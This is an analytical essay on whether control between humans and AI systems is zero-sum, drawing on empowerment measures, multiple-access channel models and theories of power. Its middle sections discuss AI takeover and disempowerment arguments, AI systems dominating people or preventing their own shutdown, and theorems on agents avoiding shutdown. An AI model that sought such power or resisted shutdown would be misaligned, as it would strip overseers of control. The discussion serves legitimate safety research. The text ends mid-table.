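# Whether Control Between Humans and AI Systems Is Zero-Sum or Positive-Sum

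## What it means for control to be zero-sum

Control between people and AI systems is zero-sum if every gain in control by an AI system comes with an equal loss for people. It is positive-sum if an AI system can gain control while people keep or increase theirs. The question matters in AI safety because some researchers expect a "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence as firms, states and households pass more of their decisions to AI systems. Others see the same systems as tools that let their users do more. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is.

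Machines differ in how much control they gain when people use them. When a shopkeeper adds up the day's takings on a pocket calculator, the calculator has nothing to decide, because she still picks the numbers and they determine the total. Her totals are right more often than they were on paper, and it is hard to name anything she has lost except practice.

A pilot who engages an autopilot hands over the many small adjustments that hold the aircraft to a heading and an altitude. She still chooses the heading and altitude. The aircraft turns when she enters a new heading, and she can switch the autopilot off.

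A firm might let an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, handle its software purchasing. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported that companies can give such agents a budget and rules for choosing products on Amazon's marketplace for business software. According to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*, the firm also defines the permitted product categories and decides which purchases need a person's approval. Within those limits, the agent chooses the product and pays for it.

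Decision control is making the choices oneself rather than leaving them to someone or something else. The shopkeeper keeps almost all of it, the pilot hands over the small adjustments, and the firm's buyers hand over whole purchases. Outcome control is how much the outcome would change if one chose differently. Goal attainment is getting the outcome one wants, whatever caused it.

These can change in different directions within a single purchase. Suppose an office manager needs a video-conferencing service. Last year she compared four products and picked one. This year the agent compares two hundred and buys one that is cheaper and suits the firm better. Her decision control has fallen and her goal attainment has risen. Her outcome control may have risen or fallen. If the agent would have bought a different product had her brief required the data to stay in Europe, the purchase still depends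 on her, and over a wider range than the four products she compared last year. If the agent would have bought the same product whatever she wrote, perhaps because it favours one seller, she has no outcome control, and she may not notice because she is pleased with the product.

Savings figures cannot show which of these two situations holds. PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026) relays a claim by Ramp, which sells purchasing software, that its procurement customers cut their vendor costs by 16% a year on average and save 46 hours of manual work a month. This is a seller's claim about goal attainment, and Ramp made it on the day it announced its new purchasing agents, so it can hardly reflect what those agents do. Even a perfect audit of the savings would not show whether a different instruction would have led to a different purchase.

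The same problem arises in economics. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, considered a consumer who can afford many bundles of goods and picks the best one. If every other bundle is taken away, standard consumer theory counts her as exactly as well off as before, because she ends up with the same goods. Sen replied that the extent of her freedom is a separate question from its importance to her well-being, and that her freedom can change while what she gets does not. In the terms used here, she has lost her outcome control even though her goal attainment is unchanged.

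A person can also have outcome control without decision control. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, takes from Sen the case of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment that they think would improve her chances of recovery, because she would have refused it. She makes no decision, but the outcome follows her preference. Pettit adds that she has control only if the outcome would have followed her preference whatever she preferred. A prisoner who comes to like prison gets what he wants, but he doesn't control the outcome, because he would be in prison even if he wanted to leave.

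Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which combines outcome control and goal attainment. They exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion. For example, humanity wants the sun to rise and it does, but humanity does not control it. Keeping the two separate is more useful for asking what an AI system takes from people or gives them, because a system can raise one and lower the other.

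### Kinds of sum

In game theory, the players' payoffs in a zero-sum game always add up to zero, and in a constant-sum game they always add up to some fixed number. The difference doesn't matter here because in both, what one side gains the other loses. Applying this idea to control requires measuring people's control and the AI system's control on the same scale and adding them. If people go from 6 units to 4 while the AI system goes from 2 to 4, the total stays at 8 and the change is zero-sum. A change is positive-sum if the total rises and negative-sum if it falls.

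A change can be positive-sum even if people lose control. If people go from 6 units of control to 3 and the AI system goes from 2 to 9, the total rises from 8 to 12, but people lose half of what they had. Anyone who worries about human control therefore needs to know how much control people have as well as the total.

Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. One of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges become less able to reach correct verdicts, but no AI system gains any ability to pick the verdict. Such negative-sum changes are easy to overlook because talk of "losing control to AI" suggests that the AI system gained what people lost.

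To calculate whether control is zero-sum, one must first choose a measure, a baseline for comparison, and the people whose control counts. The choice of measure alone can determine the answer. If decision control is measured by the share of a firm's purchases that each party decides, it is zero-sum by definition, because shares add up to 100% and every point the agent gains is a point that people lose. Counting the number of decisions instead can change the result. Suppose people keep making their 100 purchases a month while the agent makes 900 small ones that nobody had time for before. The human share falls from 100% to 10%, but the number of human decisions stays at 100.

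The amount people use AI is also a poor measure of how much control they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone writes all their code with AI, the post argues, that does not by itself show that they have lost anything important. A better sign would be people rubber-stamping the AI system's decisions, which the post suggests testing by sending the human overseer examples they ought to flag and checking whether they do.

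### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory offers a measure of outcome control that does not depend on counting decisions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 under the name empowerment, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard account. They treat an agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the later state of the world, as the agent's sensors register it, as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

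E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a. The mutual information I(A; S′) equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), which is the uncertainty about the later state before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. It is zero bits if knowing the action doesn't help predict the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over p(a), so it measures how much an agent could influence the later state, not how much it does. A pilot who never touches the heading dial has as much empowerment as one who keeps turning it, provided that the dial works equally well for both.

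In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. Four reachable outcomes give 2 bits, and eight give 3. An agent with ten buttons that all do the same thing has zero bits. Salge and colleagues use the example of a maze in which an agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. On an open square it can be in any of five places after one move, which is about 2.3 bits. At a dead end it can only stay or go back the way it came, which is 1 bit.

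Noise lowers the capacity. If two buttons each always light their own lamp, the user has a capacity of 1 bit. The capacity falls to about 0.53 bits if each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, and to zero if each does so half the time.

The formula contains no goals, which Salge and colleagues count as an advantage. They observe that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew even with no bottle in sight, because it is good to be prepared. For the question of human control, the lack of goals is also the measure's main weakness, since an agent usually cares about some outcomes and not others.

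*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly empowerment can mislead. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three moves in which to reach it, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8 options per move and 512 possible histories over three moves, or 9 bits. (The paper counts whole histories, not just final states.) The second set moves the person to a goal. They can reach any of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would turn on the switches, and the person would reach no goal, although the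 other controls would have let them reach any of the four.

The example is contrived, but the gap remains without the useless switches. In 1,000 randomly generated environments where every outcome was somebody's possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the states by empowerment and by a score derived from goal attainment. The rankings had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is full agreement, so influence and attainment are related, but loosely.

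In their other example, a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers it 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, and the person keeps acting as before, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits about which goal they were pursuing, but they never get what they want. A person who found out about the swap could press the other button, so they had the influence all along but didn't know how to use it. The forum post on disempowerment makes the same point with a remote control to the universe whose buttons nobody has explained. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has.

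One fix is to count only some features of the later state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor", a filter that selects the components the agent seeks to control. This helps, but whoever sets the filter must already know what the agent cares about. Another formal measure, POWER, accounts for goals by averaging over many that the agent might have.

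### Compared with what, and for whom

Suppose a planner can bring about 4 outcomes (2 bits) unaided, 16 (4 bits) with last year's AI assistant, and 8 (3 bits) with this year's, which is more capable but settles more matters by itself. With this year's assistant, she has one bit more than with no AI system and one bit less than with the weaker assistant. If she had asked this year's assistant for a list of options instead of a finished plan, she might have had 32 outcomes (5 bits) within reach, which is 2 bits more than she has now. Someone who says the assistant empowers her and someone who says it disempowers her can both be right, because they may be comparing it with different alternatives.

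Published models differ in this choice. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) compares what people get from a bargain with AI systems to what they consumed before AI existed. It also considers people who value control (the ability to correct the AI system) separately from consumption. For them, it assumes that no gain in consumption makes up for losing all control, so a population that becomes richer but has no control left is worse off than before.

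*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses another AI assistant as the baseline. It measures how much influence a person has over later states alongside this reference assistant, then subtracts the influence the same person has when an assistant follows its trained policy. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. This is a convenient stand-in for no help, but it is not quite the same as having no assistant, because a random one still moves things around.

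Yang and colleagues are mainly interested in whose control counts. Each of their simulated worlds is a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, a user, a bystander, and an assistant trained to help the user alone. They tested 400 random layouts, in four sets of 100 with assistants of differing abilities. The bystander lost influence in between 27% and 96% of cases, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. Both extremes came from the same 100 layouts, in which the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost influence in 96% of these layouts when the assistant inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment. These percentages come from small grids with bystanders who never adapt, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in offices or homes. The results do show that an assistant can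 take control from one person while serving another, so measuring "human control" as a single quantity requires a decision about how to combine different people's control. When the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander often gained influence, but the user's reward fell.

A firm's AI purchasing agent raises the same difficulty. The finance director who writes its rules may now shape a thousand purchases she never used to see, while employees who once picked their own software no longer do. Chin and colleagues would add that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A director who leaves small orders to the agent but approves large contracts herself gives up many decisions, though perhaps few that she cares about.

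Two intuitions underlie the formal definitions, and most people find both appealing. One is that control is like a steering wheel, which only one driver can use at a time, so the more a machine steers, the less a person does. The other is that control is like a lever, which lets a person move a stone she couldn't move by hand, without reducing her own part in the work.

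## Power over others and power to act

The steering-wheel picture leads to a short argument that people must lose power as AI systems gain it. Power has a dual nature: whenever one party gains it, another loses it. AI systems will gain a great deal of power. Other parties will therefore lose power, and people will probably be among them. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for reasons of his own, also concludes that highly capable AI absorbs human power.)

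In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, circulated in 2024, Bales argues that the word "power" shifts between two meanings. Power-over is the capacity to get another party to do what it otherwise would not do. One party can have it only if another is subject to it, as a victim is to a blackmailer. Power-to is the capacity to bring about a wide range of results. Bales's example is a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The money she earns lets her do more, and her patients can do more too because they are well again.

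Forecasts that AI systems will gain power are about power to act. Joe Carlsmith, whose definition Bales adopts, counts as power anything, such as money or computing technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. The first premise is true of power over others, but the second is about power to act, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Even the first premise needs narrowing. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to say that he disempowers them. Only illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers them. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against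 the interests of those subject to it.

Bales also avoids calling power "zero-sum". The term suggests that the loser loses the same thing the winner gains, and in its numerical sense it requires a common measure on which gains and losses cancel out. Suppose the software that runs a warehouse comes to dictate a worker's every movement. The software gains control over what she does, and she loses the freedom to set her own pace. We can know that the gain and the loss occur together without having a unit in which to add them. Evidence that AI systems dominate people would therefore show that people had lost something, but not whether total control had stayed the same.

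### Power over people

Bales then asks what would repair the argument. He assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and that their goals will include no concern for human flourishing, and he looks for three kinds of human loss: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitated people lose the power to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. If people had secure homes and friendships but an AI system wrote their laws, they would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

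An AI system that wants power to act also has reason to want power over people, because it could then use their labour and stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. If it got such power, it would probably dominate them, since it would be using them for its own ends. One could dispute whether an AI system dominates human workers it pays well, because they benefit even though it doesn't pay them for their sake. Bales would still call this domination, though with benefits to weigh against the harm.

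The other two losses, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, are harder to derive. People who work for an AI system can still build good lives on their wages, and a system that fears human interference might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Bales thinks these losses become plausible mainly if some AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For example, a stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on one particular trade within the next minute has little use for control of civilisation. But if its goal is to make money, with no limit on how much, when or how, a little more human labour always helps and even slight human interference reduces its profits. Bales says it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals.

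He mentions in a footnote that many systems with narrow goals might together have the same effect as one with a broad goal, but he sets this aside as too complex for his paper. The possibility deserves more weight, because gradual disempowerment can happen even if no system has a goal of unlimited scope.

The argument also depends on AI systems having intermediate capability. A weak system can't gain power over people, and a very strong one may have no reason to, because it does every task better than they do and has nothing to fear from them. Bales calls this middle range the Goldilocks zone. If capabilities grow fairly continuously, AI systems will pass through it at some point. But the zone may not exist, since any system able to overpower people might already be too capable to need them. It might also be temporary, in which case a system that had dominated people for a while could later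 leave them alone.

Within that range, an AI system could still buy what it wants. Nations sometimes use war to take what other nations produce, but war harms even the winner, and trade is often the better choice. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation from people, who could use the AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals. Trade can also discourage fighting, because both sides would lose the trade if they fought.

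These two safeguards don't combine well. Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country then depends less on any one partner. He infers that trade might do most to keep the peace in a world with a single advanced AI system, but people in that world would have no rival system to ally with. Trade can also be a means of control, as critics say of China's Belt and Road loans, so peaceful dealings wouldn't guarantee that people kept their power. But anyone who expects people to lose power through peaceful dealings has to explain how, and that explanation is more complicated than one based on conquest.

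### Power through resources

In Bales's other repaired argument, AI systems may disempower people through how they acquire power to act or what they do with it, even if they control no one at the outset.

Acquiring resources is sometimes harmless. A company that invents a better mining method may increase the supply for everyone. But if a region has 100 units of cheap electricity and AI data centres take 30, other users have 70 left until somebody builds more. Theft reduces what others have more directly. Using resources can also affect other people. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who cultivate land or poison forests change the conditions under which others live. An AI system that reshaped the land for its own purposes could likewise leave people with less power without giving them orders.

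A system with nothing to gain from people's work and nothing to fear from their anger might still want the resources they live on, so this argument doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme version, in which an AI system doesn't hate people but has another use for the atoms in their bodies. Broadly scoped goals also matter, since a system with modest goals needs only modest resources. Bales allows that a great many modest systems could together deprive people of what they need.

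An AI system could use its resources to gain power over people and so dominate them, as in the earlier argument. It could incapacitate people by taking nearly everything. It could also disenfranchise them without taking anything they now have. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. People could still run the Earth as they liked, but would have no say in most of what happened.

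Whether this is a loss depends on the measure and the baseline. Compared with today, people have lost none of their ability to act but almost all of their share of total influence. Compared with a future in which they had settled the galaxy themselves, they have lost a great deal of both. Bales calls the case disenfranchisement, which he defines as losing the influence people would otherwise have had, but he accepts that some would deny it is disempowerment.

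He concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if one grants the strongest assumptions about AI systems, but that the case for those assumptions is still speculative.

### Whether AI agents will seek power

Both repaired arguments assume that AI systems will seek power. The usual argument for this assumption is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to make paperclips and an agent that wants to cure diseases would both do better with more money, and neither can do anything if someone switches it off.

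Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that they will. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility: it scores every outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. The scores are random, so nobody knows in advance which outcomes the agent prefers. Its power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

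Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will favour. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please scores three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected score is 1 under the first option, since it can rule out the only bad outcome, and 5/6 under the second. An agent that is hard to please scores one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected score is 1/3 under the first option and 1/2 under the second. So which option gives more useful power depends on what the agent wants.

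The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents would be tempted to try, unless they were already doing well or trying meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what AI systems will do in a world of many competing powers, where none can hope for near-absolute power.

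Thorstad is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and that an agent can pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI agents would lack any such restraint.

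Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who shuffle an agent's rewards among different states of the world in every possible way. Under most shuffles, the agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting someone shut it down, since shutdown is a single state from which it can reach no other. Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and though swapping those two values would make him a robber, it is no accident that he has the values he does. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would choose to enter it. Either designers can easily fix agents that resist shutdown, or counting states is a poor guide to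 what agents will do.

These objections work against anyone who infers power-seeking from counting alone, but they don't show that training will produce agents with restraint. Thorstad's evidence for that includes a conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which he asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible. It declined to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an AI agent does when it has a task and the tools to act. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. In both papers, whether AI systems will seek power depends on what training produces, and neither paper tests that.

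An agent can seek power without seeking to take it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has less because the others have it too. But they couldn't all use this power at once to get different pizzas. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other. There is also a theorem that, under certain conditions, total power is constant among people whose goals are directly opposed.

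### The same dispute about human societies

Social theorists argued about whether power is a fixed quantity long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) finds both views in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good, which is power to act. In an earlier work, he wrote that power is only the excess of one man's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Read explains that the definition is general, while the other passage describes people in conflict. The definition does not require one person to gain at another's expense.

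Read shows how a choice of method can bring back the zero-sum view. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. B might be better off for it, as a pupil is with a good teacher. But Dahl and his colleagues studied power in American politics by looking at whose preferences won when groups clashed. This method will find winners and losers regardless of what happens when people cooperate.

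In *The Structure of Power in American Society*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills also said that the basic problem of power is who makes the decisions about how people live, or who fails to make decisions that could be made. Barratt (2014), in *C. Wright Mills and the Theorists of Power*, says Mills was trying to warn Americans that business, political and military elites had become dominant while the public grew apathetic. Mills's question is about control over decisions, which is zero-sum when measured by each group's share of them.

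The American social theorist Talcott Parsons reviewed Mills's *The Power Elite* in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957). He objected that Mills treated power as a fixed sum, which some people hold at the expense of others, and so overlooked what a society can achieve through it. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* explains the distinction Parsons drew. Distributive power is A's power over B, and its total is fixed. Collective power is the power of A and B together, which they can increase by cooperating.

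Parsons later compared the growth of power to the growth of credit. If savers deposit $100 in a bank and the bank lends $80 of it, the savers can still withdraw their $100 on demand, and the borrower has $80 to spend. Purchasing power has risen from $100 to $180, as long as the savers don't all want their money at once. In the same way, voters who trust a government give it authority without specifying every use, and the government can then commit the country to projects that no group of voters could carry out. The voters can still withdraw their support, and if trust collapses, power shrinks as credit does in a bank run.

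The comparison shows how total power can grow, but not that people who lend their power can get it back. A voter may be unable to take power back from a government that ignores elections, just as a saver can't withdraw money from a bank that has locked its doors. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), a critique in the journal *Sociology*, argued that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the view he wanted to replace, because he dismissed most of the disputed points as unimportant.

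Arnold Tannenbaum, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tried to measure the total amount of control in an organisation. He and his colleagues asked members how much influence each level of the hierarchy had, and plotted the average answers on a "control graph", with the levels along the bottom and the amount of control up the side. The slope of the line shows how control is distributed, and its average height shows how much there is in total. Suppose that on a five-point scale one firm's managers score 4, its supervisors 3 and its workers 2, for a total of 9. In another firm the scores are 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 11. The supervisors and workers in the second firm have more control than those in the first, and the managers have the same amount.

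Organisations differed in their total amount of control as well as in how it was distributed across levels. *Control in Organizations* (Tannenbaum, 1962) reports some evidence that organisations in which every level exercises more control are also more effective. Tannenbaum defines control as intentionally affecting what another person or group will do, which is much closer to power-over than to power-to. The total amount of power-over can grow because it can be mutual. If a foreman listens to his workers and they take more notice of him, each side has more influence over the other. Each is also subject to more influence, and Tannenbaum observes that people are generally less free to determine their own conduct the more others control it. An increase in one party's power over another can therefore reduce the other's freedom even when the total amount of power-over rises.

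His surveys suggest that people in organisations may not see it this way. In 98% of the organisations he describes, workers felt that, as a group, they had less control than they should. None of the groups of supervisors who answered the same questions thought workers should have more. Tannenbaum doesn't report their reasons, but we would expect this result if supervisors thought that any gain for workers would reduce their own control.

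The ratings provide the common measure that Bales found missing, but they measure perceived influence. Two workforces with the same influence may rate it differently, one as "a great deal" and the other as "some". The link with effectiveness could also arise because success makes it easier for firms to give their staff more say.

Tannenbaum cites a comparison by Floyd Mann and Richard Hoffman of two power plants, one newly automated and the other less so. Workers in the automated plant reported that they exercised more control, made important decisions about the work and had significant influence on their supervisors. They were also more often tense when equipment was starting up or shutting down. The plants may have differed in other ways, so the study can't establish that automation gave the workers their extra control. But it is an early case in which workers in a more automated workplace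 reported having more control.

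## When a person and an AI system act through the same channel

In an automated power plant, the operators and the control system can both open and close the boiler's valves, so the steam pressure depends on both. If the control system gains influence over the pressure, the operators may lose some. How much they lose depends partly on how the valves connect to the boiler, which a survey of perceived influence can't show.

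Information theory models such situations as a multiple-access channel, in which several senders act on one shared output. The model comes from communication, where several transmitters may have to share one receiver. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) notes that the louder one sender is, the harder it is for the receiver to hear the others.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, applied the model to agents that share a world. Two agents can observe what either of them does only through the world's next state. The paper calls this state a choke point because the agents' later observations can't carry more information about their actions than it does. To study it in isolation, Capdepuy and colleagues assume that the agents act once, simultaneously, that both see the whole result, and that the world always starts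 in the same state.

### The capacity region

Let X1 be the person's action, X2 the AI system's action and Y the outcome. The basic model assumes that the two choose independently, so neither action gives any clue to the other. Suppose they act many times, and an observer who sees only the outcomes tries to work out what each of them was doing. R1 is the number of bits per round that the observer can recover about the person's choices, and R2 is the same for the AI system. For given probabilities of the actions, the rates have three limits:

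R1 ≤ I(X1; Y | X2)

R2 ≤ I(X2; Y | X1)

R1 + R2 ≤ I(X1, X2; Y)

I(X1; Y | X2) is how much the outcome reveals about the person's action to someone who already knows the AI system's action. I(X2; Y | X1) reverses the roles. I(X1, X2; Y) is how much the outcome reveals about both actions together. The capacity region is the set of all pairs of rates that the person and the AI system can reach, including by alternating between different ways of acting. The information theorists Ahlswede and Liao worked out this region in the early 1970s.

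Both parties can have their maximum at once if the limit on the total is at least as large as their two separate limits added together. Otherwise, they compete for at least some of the capacity, and one can have its maximum only if the other accepts less.

The separate limits are calculated as if the other party's action were known. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that an agent can't know what another is doing at the same moment unless both base their actions on a common source. If the AI system's action is unknown, the person's influence is only I(X1; Y), which can be much lower.

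### Four ways to connect two switches

In the simplest examples, the person and the AI system each have a two-position switch. The switches can be wired to the outcome in several ways.

Suppose the person and the AI system each have a switch that works a separate lamp. There are four possible outcomes, so the total is 2 bits. The person's lamp depends only on her switch, so she has 1 bit whatever the AI system does.

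A person and an AI system each have one switch for the same lamp, which has three levels of brightness depending on whether 0, 1 or 2 switches are on. Each can have up to 1 bit of control, but their total can't exceed 1.5 bits. If the AI system sets its switch by tossing a coin that the person can't see, the lamp is at its middle level half the time, and an observer then can't tell whose switch is on. The person therefore has 0.5 bits of control. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* works through the same arithmetic with two senders who each flash a weak or a strong pulse of light at a receiver that measures the combined brightness.

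She can have a full bit while the AI system has half a bit, if the AI system's settings contain enough repetition for the observer to work them out despite the ambiguous rounds. The observer can then subtract the AI system's contribution from the brightness to find her setting.

Suppose the two switches control one light, as at the top and bottom of a staircase, so that flipping either one changes it. The light is on or off, so the total is 1 bit. If the AI system sets its switch by tossing a coin, the person has no influence, because the light is equally likely to be on or off wherever she puts her switch.

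**Approval gate.** A purchase goes through only if the person and the AI system both approve it, so the total is again 1 bit. If the AI system decides by coin toss, the person's "no" always blocks the purchase, but her "yes" succeeds only half the time, which gives her about 0.32 bits.

The table shows the person's control under three policies of the AI system. In the last column, the system sees her choice before it acts and tries to make that choice irrelevant.

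| Wiring | Total if both act independently | AI switch random | AI switch fixed at a known, helpful setting | AI system moves second and opposes her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 2 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | 1.5 bits | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stair light | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval gate | 1 bit | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |

Only wiring the two switches to separate lamps protects the person's control from every policy the AI system might follow. With the other wirings, she can have all the control that one switch can give her or none, depending on that policy, even though the AI system has just one switch in every case.

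When the AI system's setting is fixed, the person's control can depend on which setting it is. At the approval gate, she makes the decision if the AI system always says yes, but has no say if it always says no. On the stairs, she can control the light with either setting, but she has to know which one it is. If she doesn't, the light still depends entirely on her switch, but she can't tell which position turns it on. Like the person with the swapped connections in the example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, she then has influence without knowing how to use it.

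The AI system's choices can also be partly predictable. If it approves nine purchases in ten at random, the person has about 0.76 bits at the gate. Noise from other sources similarly reduces the total. *Deterministic Identification Over Multiple-Access Channels* (2023) gives the same limit for noisy versions of the stair light and the gate: R1 + R2 ≤ 1 − H2(q), where q is the probability that noise reverses the outcome and H2(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether it did. If q is one in ten, the person and the AI system have only 0.53 bits to divide between them.

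The influence a person loses doesn't always go to the AI system. Suppose the AI system stops leaving its stair switch alone and starts setting it by coin toss, while the person also varies her switch unpredictably. Her influence falls from 1 bit to 0. The AI system's influence, measured in the same way, is also 0, because an observer who knows only the position of its switch learns nothing about the light. The two switches together still determine the light completely. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) calls this synergy, because the pair transmits 1 bit that neither party transmits alone. The parties' separate influences therefore add up to less than their joint influence.

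Deliberate opposition can also be negative-sum. To cancel the person's switch on the brightness lamp, the AI system must always set its own switch to the opposite position, which keeps the lamp at its middle level. At the gate, it must always refuse. In both cases, only one outcome is possible while it opposes her. On the stairs, it can cancel her switch and still choose whether the light is on or off, so it gains exactly the bit she loses. The stair light is the only one of the four wirings where the AI system can take all her control and still have a choice of its own.

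These examples can't show an AI system raising a person above 1 bit, because a switch with two positions can't express more than that.

### What coordination adds

The totals in the table assume that the person and the AI system choose independently. If they coordinate, the total for the brightness lamp can rise. When each sets a switch by an independent coin toss, the lamp is at its middle level half the time and at each of the other two levels a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. If they match their switches in two rounds out of three, the three levels become equally common and the total rises to log2 3, about 1.58 bits.

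Capdepuy and colleagues also measured coordination in bits, as the mutual information between the two actions. The brightness lamp needs about 0.082 bits of coordination to reach its maximum, where it gains about 0.085 bits. They had expected the gain not to exceed the coordination, as was the case for most of the channels they examined. They couldn't explain the exception, but they suggest that the shared information may somehow count twice.

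They sampled channels from a set of about 1.5 million, each with two actions per agent and four possible outcomes, and found none in which coordination more than doubled the total. Capdepuy reports that he could not prove that this limit always holds.

One of their examples does reach double. It works like a vote between a person and an AI system in which a coin decides ties. The total is 0.5 bits if they vote independently and 1 bit if they always vote the same way. The person's own control varies even more. She has about 0.19 bits if the AI system votes at random and 0.32 if she knows that it always votes yes. She has the full bit if it waits for her vote and copies it, and none if it always votes against her. In this setup, an AI system that reacts to her can give her more control than one that doesn't.

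Capdepuy and colleagues let both agents base their actions on a common source, then counted only the information in the outcome that wasn't already in the source. Counted this way, coordination never raises the total, which suggests that the extra bits belong to whoever supplies the common plan rather than to the two agents separately. When the AI system copies the person's vote, the plan is hers, but if both follow a recommendation from the company that built the system, much of the influence may be the company's.

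Coordination can also change how two parties divide a fixed total. On the stairs, the person and the AI system can take turns, each leaving their own switch alone in half the rounds. Each then has 0.5 bits, which they couldn't both have if they acted at the same time without a signal for whose turn it was. Capdepuy and colleagues call such a channel weakly interfering because coordination changes only the division. They call the brightness lamp and the vote strongly interfering because coordination also raises the total.

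Their most concrete example has two agents on a row of tiles. The agents can't occupy the same tile, and if both move towards the same empty one, chance decides who gets it. When each agent can only move left or right, the total is 2 bits at all three starting distances, with or without coordination. When they can also stay where they are, the totals are higher:

| Starting position | Total if independent | Total if coordinated |
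|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One empty tile between them | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
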